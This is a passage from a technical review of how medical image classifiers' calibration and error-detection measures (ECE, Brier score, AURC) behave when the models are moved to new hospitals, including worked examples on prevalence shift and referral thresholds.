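Poyrazer and colleagues then applied the networks, without retraining, to 1,744 photographs of 874 patients at a hospital in Brest, France. Only 26.2% of these needed referral. The Indian hospital had used several camera models, while the French one had used only one. They fitted the temperatures on Indian images and left them unchanged for the French ones. All the results below are after temperature scaling.

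| Encoder | AUC, India | AUC, France | ECE, India | ECE, France | Brier, India | Brier, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.014 | 0.109 | 0.044 | 0.127 |
| RETFound | 0.984 | 0.697 | 0.018 | 0.086 | 0.049 | 0.185 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.981 | 0.745 | 0.022 | 0.149 | 0.052 | 0.182 |

On the Indian images, the encoders performed almost equally well, and all were well calibrated even before temperature scaling. On the French images, ECE rose to between 0.086 and 0.149, and all three were overconfident by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. Temperature scaling had little effect there, lowering ECE by 0.004 for MedSigLIP and 0.014 for EfficientNet-B0 and raising it by 0.002 for RETFound.

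RETFound had the lowest ECE on the French images, although it was the worst at separating patients. Its Brier score of 0.185 was far worse than MedSigLIP's 0.127. A model that predicted the local prevalence of 0.262 for every French patient would have a Brier score of 0.262 × 0.738 = 0.193. RETFound improved on that by only 4%, compared with 6% for EfficientNet-B0 and 34% for MedSigLIP.

Poyrazer and colleagues attribute RETFound's low ECE to its many probabilities near 0.5, where its accuracy was also close to chance. This can't be the whole explanation, because its Brier score would have been close to 0.25 if nearly all its probabilities had been near 0.5. Prevalence may also have lowered the ECE. About 74% of the French images needed no referral, so a model that called almost every image healthy with a confidence of about 0.75 would also have a low ECE.

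RETFound's ECE was 0.023 lower than MedSigLIP's, a difference only slightly larger than the standard deviation of RETFound's ECE across the five folds (0.020). The difference in Brier score, which favors MedSigLIP, is more certain. Resampling whole patients put it at 0.043 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.056), which is smaller than the 0.058 difference between the averages in the table but still large.

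The same pattern appeared when Poyrazer and colleagues had the networks predict the exact grade. RETFound's ECE on the French images was slightly lower than MedSigLIP's (0.208 against 0.216), but its Brier score, summed over the five grades, was much higher (0.673 against 0.536). RETFound and EfficientNet-B0 identified none of the 270 images with mild retinopathy, and Poyrazer and colleagues report that both made such mistakes with confidences of 0.9 to 1.0. A screening programme that sent only uncertain images to a specialist would miss errors like these.

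The benchmark is good evidence that ECE can mislead, but weaker evidence about which encoder is best. RETFound's designers intended users to retrain the whole network, and doing so on the same Indian images raised its AUC on the French ones from 0.697 to 0.822. MedSigLIP also received images with four times as many pixels, which helps with tiny lesions. Part of its training data is not public and may include some of the test images.

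### Comparing Brier scores across sites

Poyrazer and colleagues recommend the Brier score as a reporting standard. This works well within one test set, because all the models are tested on the same patients and so have the same uncertainty term. Between sites, a difference in Brier score can come from calibration, discrimination or differences in the patients. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the related point that average scores of this kind don't measure calibration directly, because a model can score far worse than the ideal classifier and still be calibrated.

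Prevalence alone can change the Brier score considerably. A model that gives every patient the local prevalence is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Its Brier score would be 0.241 on the Indian images and 0.193 on the French ones. In a population where 1% of patients have the disease, it would be 0.0099, far better than MedSigLIP's 0.044 in India.

A classifier can have a lower Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated. In the balanced clinic, the classifier with calibrated predictions of 0.8 or 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose another clinic has a disease rate of 5% and its model predicts 0.15 for every patient. Those predictions are three times too high, but the model's Brier score is 0.0575.

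Dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty term, as in the comparison with guessing, removes the direct effect of prevalence but not the effect of how hard the cases are. The same classifier will have lower resolution at a specialist hospital that receives mostly borderline patients, even if every probability is right. To find out whether calibration has changed between sites, an analyst therefore has to report reliability and resolution separately or draw the calibration curves.

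### Finding errors by their confidence

Other researchers care less about the probabilities than about which predictions a doctor should check. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) starts from the aim of preventing silent failures, which are wrong predictions that the system accepts because it assigned them high confidence. A hospital can prevent them by using a more accurate classifier or by sending low-confidence cases to a doctor.

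Let τ be the lowest confidence at which the hospital accepts a prediction. Coverage is the share of cases with a confidence of at least τ, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising τ lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if confidence ranks the cases well. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

Three hypothetical models each classify 1,000 cases and get 800 right. Model A gives every case a confidence of 0.8. Model B gives 0.85 to 800 cases, of which 680 are right, and 0.60 to the other 200, of which 120 are right. Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated. Model C divides the cases the same way as B but gives them confidences of 0.99 and 0.90, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.172.

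A doctor has time to review 200 cases and takes the ones with the lowest confidence scores. A gives every case the same confidence, so the doctor has to pick at random and finds about 40 errors. With B or C, the doctor finds 80.

| | ECE | Brier score | Errors found in 200 reviews | Error rate in the other 800 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.160 | about 40 | 20% | 0.200 |
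| Model B | 0 | 0.150 | 80 | 15% | 0.155 |
| Model C | 0.172 | 0.184 | 80 | 15% | 0.155 |

The last column is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. For A, the risk is 0.20 at every level. For B and C, it is 0.15 up to a coverage of 0.8 and then rises to 0.20, so the area is 0.8 × 0.15 plus about 0.2 × 0.175. A model with the same accuracy whose 200 errors had the lowest confidences would have an AURC of about 0.02.

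ECE can't distinguish A from B, even though B leads the doctor to twice as many errors. The Brier score does distinguish them, but it ranks C below A because C's poor calibration worsens its score more than its better ranking improves it. That order is wrong for a hospital that only wants to know which cases to review. Jaeger and colleagues therefore argue that researchers who want to detect errors should use AURC and treat calibration as a separate task.

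They also object to judging error ranking without accuracy. A classifier can improve a common measure of ranking, the AUC for separating right predictions from wrong ones, by making more easy-to-spot errors. Their example is ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate how far to trust a classifier's prediction. On two collections of everyday photographs, ConfidNet separated errors better than confidence averaged over many dropout predictions. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had a lower (better) AURC than ConfidNet on both collections, 0.0052 against 0.0053 and 0.067 against 0.073.

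Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors with the highest confidence. When coverage is very low, the hospital accepts only a handful of cases, so one error among them greatly raises the risk. With 1,000 cases, an error in the most confident prediction adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the confidence ranking.

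Traub and colleagues divide the number of accepted errors by all cases instead of by the accepted ones. The error at the top then counts about twice as much as the one in the middle. The new area is 0.10 for model A and 0.08 for B and C. In their tests, switching from AURC to the new area substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets, so small differences in published AURCs deserve little trust.

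Rounding can also affect the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high confidences to exactly 1, so those cases can't be ranked against each other. Using 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95 for a vision transformer on everyday photographs, but it made no difference on slides of lymph-node tissue. ECE would hardly change, because confidences of 0.99999999 and 1 are practically the same probability.

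### The silent-failure benchmark

Bungert and colleagues applied this approach to chest X-rays pooled from three collections, magnified photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells, and CT images of lung nodules. They created several kinds of distribution shift.

For corruption, they changed the brightness of the images, blurred or distorted them, or added noise. For a change in acquisition, they held out some sources for testing: a hospital for skin lesions, a whole collection for X-rays and ten of 51 laboratory batches for cells. For a change in the form of the disease, they left two types of skin lesion out of the training data, keratosis-like growths, which they labelled benign, and actinic keratoses, which they labelled malignant. They also left out lung nodules with either spiky edges or a faint texture.

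They compared nine ways of calculating confidence. The simplest is to take the largest softmax probability. Others average it over dropout predictions, measure how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, or train the network to produce a separate confidence value, as ConfidNet does. The table gives the AURC in percent for the largest softmax probability, with the best AURC of the nine in brackets.

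| | No shift | Corruption | New source | New form of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 (14.4) | 18.6 (17.9) | 23.1 (22.1) | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.9 (0.9) | 0.8 (0.8) | 49.3 (45.5) |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 (7.5) | 55.6 (54.3) | 32.4 (31.8) | not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 (4.0) | 8.2 (7.1) | not tested | 12.1 (11.5) |

None of the specially designed confidence scores beat the largest softmax probability across the whole range of shifts. Averaging that probability over dropout predictions performed best overall, but usually by a small margin. Jaeger and colleagues had found much the same, mostly on non-medical images.

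The skin-lesion results varied greatly with the type of shift. The AURC stayed below 1% for corrupted images and new hospitals, but for new types of lesion about half of the accepted predictions were wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. Even the low figures may be misleading, because Bungert and colleagues counted every error equally when they calculated AURC, and Traub and colleagues point out that accuracy is a poor measure when one class is much more common than the other. If most of the lesions were benign, a classifier could miss many cancers and still have a low AURC.

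The best method sometimes changed between two versions of the same shift. One method performed best when Bungert and colleagues held out skin images from a New York hospital, but did poorly when they held out images from Barcelona. Dropout improved the results on brightened X-rays and worsened them on darkened ones. A test at one hospital is therefore weak evidence about which confidence score will work at another.

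Bungert and colleagues found substantial rates of silent failure in three of the four tasks and conclude that current systems are not reliable enough for high-stakes medical use. Their classifiers were convolutional networks that were state of the art in 2023. Newer networks may do better, since Jaeger and colleagues found lower AURCs for a vision transformer on most of their datasets. But the improvement came from the transformer's higher accuracy, and its confidence scores were no better at ranking errors.

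### Setting a referral threshold

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a hospital doesn't need calibrated probabilities to decide which cases to refer. It can use labelled validation cases to find the threshold that sends 20% of them to a doctor, or that keeps the error rate among accepted predictions to at most 5%, and then apply that threshold to new patients. Model C would work as well as model B for this purpose. But a clinician who compares a disease probability with a fixed treatment threshold needs the probability itself to be right, and net benefit measures how well a model serves this use.

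The weakness of the argument is that a threshold chosen at the source site doesn't guarantee the same error rate at a new one. Suppose a hospital uses model C and accepts every prediction with a confidence above 0.95. At the source site, it accepts 800 of 1,000 predictions, and 15% of those are wrong. At the new site, 900 predictions have a confidence of 0.99, and 630 of them are right. The other 100 have a confidence of 0.90, and 40 of them are right. The ranking still works, since the less confident group has twice the error rate of the other. But the hospital now accepts 900 predictions, and 30% of them are wrong. Referring the least confident 20% of cases instead of using a fixed threshold would keep the doctors' workload constant, but 30% of the accepted predictions would still be wrong.

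Jaeger and colleagues found this problem in their own experiment. They used an algorithm that accepts as many predictions as possible while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit, here 15%, with high probability. The limit held almost exactly on new images from the same source but began to fail on corrupted images. They call guarantees under unknown shifts an open problem.

They reply that calibration measured at the source site offers no better protection, and ask what guarantee a practitioner could derive from an ECE of 0.11. The example supports them here. If the new site had used model B, the model's confidence of 0.85 would have been just as wrong for a group in which 70% of predictions were right. The hospital couldn't tell from the ranking or the old calibration curve that the error rate had doubled, but with labelled cases from the new site it could move the threshold or recalibrate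 the probabilities.

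## Does calibration on clean data carry over to new sites?

A hospital considering a classifier usually receives a reliability diagram drawn from the developer's clean test set. If the points lie close to the diagonal and the ECE is 0.03, the hospital might expect an ECE of about 0.03 on its own patients. More cautiously, it might expect only that the classifier will be better calibrated on those patients than a rival with a clean ECE of 0.08. The developer might expect the correction that worked best on clean data, say temperature scaling, to work best at the hospital too.

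Calibration results on clean data could carry over to a new site in three separate senses, because the level of calibration error, the ranking of models or the ranking of calibration methods could stay the same. If error levels stayed the same, both rankings would too. But a ranking can hold even when error levels change, and a reliable ranking of models would be enough to choose between two products.

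### How a ranking can reverse

Take two hypothetical classifiers, A and B. The gap in the table is confidence minus accuracy, so a negative gap means underconfidence.

| | Clean confidence | Clean accuracy | Clean gap | Target confidence | Target accuracy | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.80 | +0.02 |

On clean data, A is perfectly calibrated and B is off by 0.10. At the target site, A is off by 0.13 and B by only 0.02. The shift pushes both models toward overconfidence by almost the same amount. Confidence minus accuracy rises by the fall in accuracy minus the fall in confidence, which is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13 for A and 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12 for B. B ends up better calibrated because it was underconfident on clean data, but its clean ECE doesn't show the direction of that error.

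Underconfidence is not always an advantage. If accuracy at the hospital had fallen only to 0.90, with the same confidences, A would be off by 0.03 and B by 0.08. The two are equally far off at an accuracy of 0.875. Which classifier is better calibrated at the hospital depends on how far accuracy falls there, which a reliability diagram made from clean data doesn't show.

If the developer corrects B by raising its confidence to match its accuracy on clean data, B becomes much like A and loses its protection under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues report a similar trade-off, finding that methods that improve calibration under shift often worsen it on clean data.

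### The level of error

In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) trained networks to recognise breast cancer using digitised film mammograms from the United States, then tested them without retraining on 1,032 images from China, 509 from India and 322 from Britain. ResNet-50 and DINOv2 had been pretrained on everyday photographs, and Mammo-CLIP and Mammo-FM on mammograms. The table gives each network's ECE.

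| | United States (source) | China (CMMD) | India (DMID) | Britain (MIAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.253 | 0.246 |
| DINOv2 | 0.083 | 0.237 | 0.374 | 0.446 |
| Mammo-FM | 0.096 | 0.319 | 0.306 | 0.360 |
| Mammo-CLIP | 0.105 | 0.403 | 0.228 | 0.360 |

Every ECE at least doubled, and DINOv2's in Britain was more than five times its source value. Chance can't explain these increases, because it would add at most about 0.07 even with only 322 images in ten bins. The source ECEs may be slightly too low, though, because Gabbualoy and colleagues used the same 714 American images to choose the best training epoch.

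They also fitted one temperature per network on the American images and applied it to the images from abroad. This lowered the ECE in all twelve cases, but only by 0.009 to 0.049. Mammo-CLIP's ECE in China fell to 0.350 and DINOv2's in Britain to 0.410.

One likely reason is prevalence. Cancer was present in 40% of the American images, 70% of the Chinese, 23% of the Indian and 16% of the British. A network that kept predicting an average cancer probability of 40% would be off by 30, 17 and 24 percentage points at the three foreign sites from the change in prevalence alone. Temperature scaling can't correct this kind of error. Prevalence is not the whole explanation, because a change in prevalence alone would have left the AUC unchanged, and every network's AUC fell by at least 0.165. The sites also differed in their detectors, patients and sources of labels, and Gabbualoy and colleagues say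 their design can't separate these causes.

The rise was even steeper for blood cells. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained a logistic regression on the features of each of 15 frozen pretrained encoders to sort white blood cells into five types. The training images came from one collection, and the test images came from that collection and three others, which had used different microscopes and, in one case, a smartphone. The average ECE was 0.004 on the source collection and 0.35 on the others. The log score rose from 0.03 to 3.2, which means that many of the wrong predictions had very high confidence. The source figure has a weakness here too, because cells from one patient may have ended up in both the training and the test data. Sharma and Tapadiva split the collection by image, since patient identifiers were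 not consistently available.

A temperature fitted at the source lowered the average ECE on the target collections only to 0.32. The classifiers were already calibrated at the source, so the fitted temperature was close to 1 and changed little. A temperature fitted with labels from each target collection lowered the ECE to 0.07. A single temperature could therefore correct most of the blood-cell calibration error, but it had to be fitted on data from the new site. Sharma and Tapadiva's correction, which adjusts the features using unlabelled target images, lowered the ECE to 0.29, or to 0.25 when combined with the source temperature.

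Chest X-rays were a partial exception in *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight vision-language models. These models classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. The researchers kept the networks frozen and learned only the text prompts, from 16 labelled images per class. On retinal photographs, ECE without any added correction was between 0.034 and 0.067 on clean data and between 0.128 and 0.337 on other collections. On microscope images of tissue, it rose from about 0.07 to between 0.19 and 0.28. On chest X-rays, it rose only from 0.078 to 0.090 for one model and from 0.240 to 0.290 for the other. These comparisons are approximate because the clean figures average over every collection of a given type, while the shifted ones come from models trained on a single collection.

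The X-ray result shows that calibration can change little at a new site, but it rests on two models and one target dataset. In the other tests, ECE rose several-fold. For example, Poyrazer and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from an Indian hospital, and ECE rose from about 0.02 to around 0.1 when they tested them on French photographs. A hospital that expects the ECE measured on clean data to hold for its own patients will usually be far too optimistic.

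A formal guarantee obtained on source data usually doesn't apply at a new hospital. Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees that the set contains the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 95%. The guarantee requires the new patients to be exchangeable with the labelled patients used to set it up, meaning that shuffling the two groups together would make no statistical difference. Patients at another hospital seldom meet that condition.

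### The ranking of models

The evidence is mixed on whether models keep their calibration ranking at new sites. In China, the four mammography networks ranked in the same order as at the source. Four networks can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of this happening at random is about 1 in 24. In India, four of the six pairs of networks reversed order. In Britain, three pairs kept their order, two reversed and one tied. DINOv2 fell from second at the source to last in both India and Britain.

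Gabbualoy and colleagues give confidence intervals for AUC but not for ECE, so the smaller reversals may be noise. They left a fifth network, Rad-DINO, out of the transfer tests because its AUC at the source was only 0.703. Its clean ECE was 0.060, the second lowest of the five, so a buyer who ranked the networks by clean calibration would have placed it second.

For a buyer, the calibration lost by trusting the clean ranking matters more than the number of reversals. ResNet-50 was best calibrated at the source, in China and in Britain. In India it came second, with an ECE 0.025 higher than Mammo-CLIP's. A buyer who chose ResNet-50 for its clean ECE would have lost little calibration, although Mammo-CLIP separated patients better at all three foreign sites.

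The retinal results of Sharifdeen and colleagues show that good calibration on clean data can be lost at new sites. The table gives ECE in percent for standard prompt training and for the same training with a penalty they designed. The penalty pushes the raw output for the correct class above the others and limits how much that lead varies.

| | Standard, clean | Standard, new sites | Penalty, clean | Penalty, new sites |
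|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP | 3.38 | 12.79 | 2.75 | 13.56 |
| QuiltNet | 3.45 | 15.42 | 2.40 | 23.72 |
| BioMedCLIP | 3.88 | 15.06 | 2.82 | 12.94 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 3.89 | 15.83 | 2.77 | 12.44 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 4.40 | 15.07 | 2.96 | 10.26 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4.44 | 33.68 | 3.43 | 20.08 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 5.82 | 16.99 | 4.82 | 15.12 |
| MedCLIP | 6.69 | 23.95 | 4.94 | 23.54 |

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. With standard training, 23 of the 28 pairs of models keep their order at the new sites, which gives a τ of 0.64. Such strong agreement would be unusual by chance, and the best model on clean data is also the best at the new sites. With the penalty, only 15 pairs keep their order and τ is 0.07. QuiltNet then has the lowest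 ECE on clean data and the highest at the new sites, 13 percentage points above the best model. The networks and images are the same in both cases, so a ranking that holds under one training method is weak evidence that the ranking will hold under another.

The blood-cell study's rankings are relevant to this claim only by analogy, because they use macro-F1, a measure of classification performance averaged over the cell types, rather than calibration. DinoBloom-L had the highest macro-F1 at the source but fell to tenth of 15 encoders on one target collection. Ranking the encoders by ECE on clean data would have been unreliable, because the average ECE was 0.004 and differences that small are largely noise.

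Huang and Razavian provide the best evidence for a stable ranking of networks by calibration, though they mainly tested whether it survives recalibration. They trained a linear classifier on top of several pretrained networks, using nine collections of retinal, tissue and chest X-ray images. Networks pretrained on the same kind of medical image generally had the lowest ECE. Temperature scaling and label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) reduced the error in some cases, but networks that were worse calibrated beforehand generally stayed worse. The choice of network therefore matters even for a developer who plans to recalibrate. Their main tests involve no change of site, so they don't show whether the better network would still be better at another hospital.

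In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler and colleagues reported that foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, tend to be underconfident on data like those they were trained for and better calibrated under shift. Classifier B shows the same pattern, so ranking models by their calibration on clean data can unfairly favour an older network. They also found that corrections fitted on clean data become less reliable as the shift grows, and occasionally make calibration worse.

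The medical results fit this only in part. Sharifdeen and colleagues also found that most of their models were underconfident on clean images, but calibration still got much worse on other collections. For CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from about 60% on the source collection to an average of 33% on the others, a drop too large for underconfidence of a few percentage points to offset. The blood-cell encoders were also foundation models, but Sharma and Tapadiva fitted the final classifiers so closely to the source data that the models weren't underconfident there, and they became strongly overconfident on data from other sites. How a developer trains the last layer may therefore matter as much as the architecture.

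### The ranking of calibration methods

Sharifdeen and colleagues tested this claim directly. They compared seven options: no correction, temperature scaling, two forms of label smoothing, a training penalty on the difference between confidence and accuracy, and two methods that keep the raw outputs within the range they had before prompt training. For each model, they ranked the seven by ECE on the source collection and again on each target collection. This gave 30 comparisons: eight models on three retinal targets each, two models on two tissue targets each, and two models on one X-ray target.

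The average τ was −0.06 and the median −0.048. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so the median corresponds to 10 pairs in the same order and 11 reversed, about what a random ordering would give. Of the 30 correlations, 13 were positive and 17 negative, and none was significantly positive.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because with only seven methods, 18 of the 21 pairs must agree before a single comparison reaches the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. The average is more informative. If the 30 comparisons were independent, its 95% interval would run from roughly −0.17 to 0.05. That would rule out anything more than a slight tendency for rankings to carry over. But 24 of the comparisons share one source and three targets, so they aren't independent and the true interval is wider.

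Two different things could produce a τ near zero. One is real reversal. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on retinal images, doing nothing gave a clean ECE of 4.4%, against 26.5% for one of the methods that limit the raw outputs. At the new sites, doing nothing gave 33.7% and the other method 15.8%. (The published table gives this method identical clean results for three pairs of different networks, which looks like a copying error, but ViT-B/16 is not among them.)

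Part of the weak agreement between method rankings on clean data and at new sites probably reflects near-ties on clean data rather than an effect of the shift. For the same network, the clean ECE was 4.44% without correction and 4.45% with one form of label smoothing. Across training runs that differed only in random seed, ECE had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 2.49 percentage points, depending on the network. The order of two such similar methods is close to random, so there is little reason to expect it to hold at a new site.

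Whether rankings hold up also depends on the metric. When Sharifdeen and colleagues used equal-count bins, rankings held up fairly well for several retinal models, but one X-ray model still showed a reversal. Equal-count bins usually estimate calibration error more accurately, so the ECE results may overstate the instability. Rankings by maximum calibration error also held up for some models, but those figures are doubtful. For one prompt-training method, the reported maximum is 1.06% but the ECE is at least 3.5%, and the largest gap can't be smaller than the average gap over the same bins.

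The penalty that Sharifdeen and colleagues propose had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 combinations of model and image type on clean data, but in only 4 of 12 at the new sites. Four is still more than the one or two expected if all eight methods were equally good, but the penalty's advantage at the new sites was not statistically significant, even against the three methods it had clearly beaten on clean data. Ovadia and colleagues had likewise found that calibration on clean data was a poor guide to calibration on corrupted photographs. A developer who picks a correction by its ECE on clean data has little reason to expect it to be the best one elsewhere.

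### What would settle the question

A decisive test of whether calibration carries over needs models and methods whose calibration clearly differs on clean data, including some that are underconfident. Otherwise, a weak correlation between calibration on clean and shifted data could mean either that the shift reversed the ranking or that the models and methods didn't really differ on clean data. Researchers should therefore train each model with several random seeds and report the direction of its error along with the ECE.

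It also needs more patients. At an accuracy of about 80%, distinguishing two models whose average gaps differ by 0.02 takes about 3,000 patients per site if the models' errors are unrelated, and fewer if the models tend to fail on the same patients. The largest foreign site in the mammography study had 1,032 images. The number of sites matters even more, because all models tested at one hospital are tested under the same shift. Testing eight models at three hospitals therefore provides little evidence about a fourth, even though it provides a lot about those three.

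Finally, the test has to separate the causes. Imaging the same patients on two scanners would isolate the effect of the equipment. Researchers can isolate much of the effect of prevalence with data they already have. The Chinese mammograms include about 310 images without cancer and 722 with it. Keeping all 310 and a random 207 of the images with cancer would restore the American prevalence of 40%. If ECE then fell most of the way back to its source value, the clean diagram would have been a reasonable guide to calibration at the new site apart from the effect of prevalence, and a hospital can often estimate prevalence from its own records. If ECE stayed high, the hospital would need labelled images to find out what had gone wrong.

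## Do artificial perturbations stand in for real clinical changes?

A hospital without labelled images of its own can ask the developer to repeat the calibration test on noisy or blurred copies of the clean test set. The result is a good guide to calibration at the hospital only if the copies differ from the originals in the same way that the hospital's cases do. But altering the pixels doesn't change the patients, their labels or the disease prevalence, all of which may differ at a new hospital.

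### How prevalence changes what a probability means

Take the patients who receive a particular disease probability p. Bayes' rule gives their odds of having the disease:

odds of disease given p = [P(p | disease) / P(p | no disease)] × prevalence odds,

where the prevalence odds are prevalence / (1 − prevalence). The ratio in brackets is how many times more often the classifier gives p to a sick patient than to a healthy one. If sick patients look the same at both sites, and healthy patients do too, this ratio doesn't change. Dividing the equation for the target site by the one for the source site then removes it:

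target odds = source odds × (target prevalence odds / source prevalence odds).

Suppose a classifier is calibrated at a source site where half of the patients have the disease, and the prevalence at the target site is 5%. At the source, a predicted probability of 0.8 is odds of 4. The prevalence odds fall from 1 at the source to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 at the target. The target odds are therefore 4 × 0.053 = 0.21, which is a probability of 0.17.

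Counting patients gives the same answer. At the source, the classifier might give a score of 0.8 to 400 of 1,000 sick patients and 100 of 1,000 healthy ones, so 400 of the 500 patients with that score (80%) have the disease. The target has 100 sick and 1,900 healthy patients. The same share of each group scores 0.8 there (40% of the sick and 10% of the healthy), which makes 40 sick and 190 healthy patients. Of these 230 patients, 40 (17%) have the disease.

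| Prediction, calibrated at 50% prevalence | True risk at 20% prevalence | True risk at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Altering the images would not reveal this error, because half of the patients in the test set are still sick however much noise the analyst adds. A classifier unaffected by the noise would keep all its points on the diagonal and still overstate the risk almost fivefold for patients at the target site given a predicted risk of 0.8.

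An analyst can simulate a prevalence shift by changing which patients are in the test set instead of altering the images, for example by leaving out most of the sick patients at random. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) used this method and found that calibration error rose with the size of the shift and that temperature scaling was not enough to prevent it. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), covers 30 medical classification tasks and reports severe effects on calibration, decision thresholds and performance estimates. Random subsampling does not change how each class looks, so these experiments show how much harm a shift in prevalence can do alone, but not how often real hospitals differ only in prevalence.

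Sharma and Tapadiva found a related problem with blood cell classifiers. Methods for adapting them without labels looked safe in tests with equal numbers of each cell type, but failed on a realistic mix.

### Prevalence corrections on real patients

The formula can also be used to correct predictions for a change in prevalence, and two medical studies have tried this. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 26.1% of the development cases were malignant, compared with 47.8% of the test cases. By the formula, a calibrated prediction of 0.30 for a development case corresponds to a risk of 0.53 for a test case. A temperature fitted on the development cases could not make this adjustment. The prevalence correction lowered the ECE on the test cases, overall and for malignant tumours.

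*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, without retraining, on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. The model uses an electrocardiogram to estimate the probability of each of 11 heart conditions and of having at least one of them. Aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was present in 5.1% of the patients, but the model's average predicted probability for it was 40.4%. Predicting 5.1% for every patient would have given a Brier score less than a quarter of the model's.

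The correction added the logit of the condition's prevalence in the training data to the logit of each prediction. This formula is for a model that behaves as if half of its training patients had the condition. At a prevalence of about 5%, it lowers a prediction of 0.40 to 0.034. The correction removed most of the overestimate without needing any outcomes from the new hospital.

EchoNext-Mini overestimated aortic stenosis by nearly as much on its own test set, though, where the average predicted probability was 0.343 and the prevalence 0.053, so the error is not an example of calibration lost between hospitals. A reliability diagram for that condition on the clean test data would have exposed the problem. Between the two sites, the average prediction rose by 0.06 while prevalence hardly changed, so this smaller shift had another cause. The AUC also fell from 0.859 to 0.783, which a pure change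 in prevalence cannot explain.

The fixed-appearance assumption fails in other cases too. The formula predicts that a model will underestimate risk where prevalence is higher than in its development data. Prevalence was higher in Innsbruck, but the coronary model tested there overestimated risk.

### Changing hospitals and changing the task

Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, compared two kinds of real shift in microscope images of tissue, using eight pretrained encoders with a logistic regression trained on their frozen features. The first experiment used images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, which annotators had labelled as tumour or normal tissue using a single definition. Training at one hospital and testing at another gave 20 ordered pairs, and the hospitals in each pair differed in scanner, staining and patients. The second experiment used four pairs of unrelated datasets, so the tissue,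 the site and the meaning of a positive label all changed. In one pair, a classifier trained to tell two types of bowel polyp apart was tested on tumours in lymph nodes.

Koyun fitted a temperature at the source and applied it at the target for each combination of encoder, source-target pair and amount of training data. Applying the temperature worsened the target ECE in 16% of combinations for the hospital pairs and 61% for the dataset pairs.

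The dataset pairs differed in much more than the label definition, so the difference can't be attributed to that change alone. The classifiers' average AUC on these pairs was about 0.5, no better than guessing, while across hospitals it was between 0.885 and 0.996 when they trained on all the source labels. Two hospitals that grade the same disease by different rules would rarely differ as much as these datasets did.

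Another of Koyun's results suggests that failed discrimination is a major cause. Adding source labels raised the target ECE in 28 of 32 combinations of encoder and dataset pair, but in only 10 of 160 combinations of encoder and hospital pair. The rise was more common in combinations with a lower target AUC, even among the hospital pairs, where the label definition never changed.

The direction of the temperature correction probably also matters. Most of Koyun's classifiers were underconfident on the source data, so the fitted temperatures were below 1 and made probabilities more extreme. For example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles a raw output of 1 and raises the confidence from 0.73 to 0.88. If the classifier is only guessing on the target data, its accuracy is 0.5, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.23 to 0.38. In the mammography study by Gabbualoy and colleagues, the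 networks were overconfident on the source data. The fitted temperatures were 1.38 or higher, which made probabilities less extreme and lowered the ECE at every foreign site.

The 16% figure also leaves out any differences in prevalence between real hospitals, because Koyun sampled equal numbers of tumour and normal images at every hospital. Even with equal prevalence, calibration varied more with the hospital where Koyun tested a classifier than with the one where it was trained. The average ECE had a standard deviation of 0.043 across target hospitals and 0.020 across source hospitals.

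### When the labels change

A perturbed image keeps the label of the clean original, so a perturbation test cannot show what happens when another hospital labels the same patients differently. Suppose a classifier gives 100 patients a disease probability of 0.8, and the source hospital counts 80 of them as diseased. If 20 of those 80 are borderline cases that the target hospital would call healthy, the observed frequency for the same patients and images drops to 0.6, and the point on the reliability diagram falls 0.2 below the diagonal.

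Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, defines annotation shift as a change in

P(assigned label | true state of the patient).

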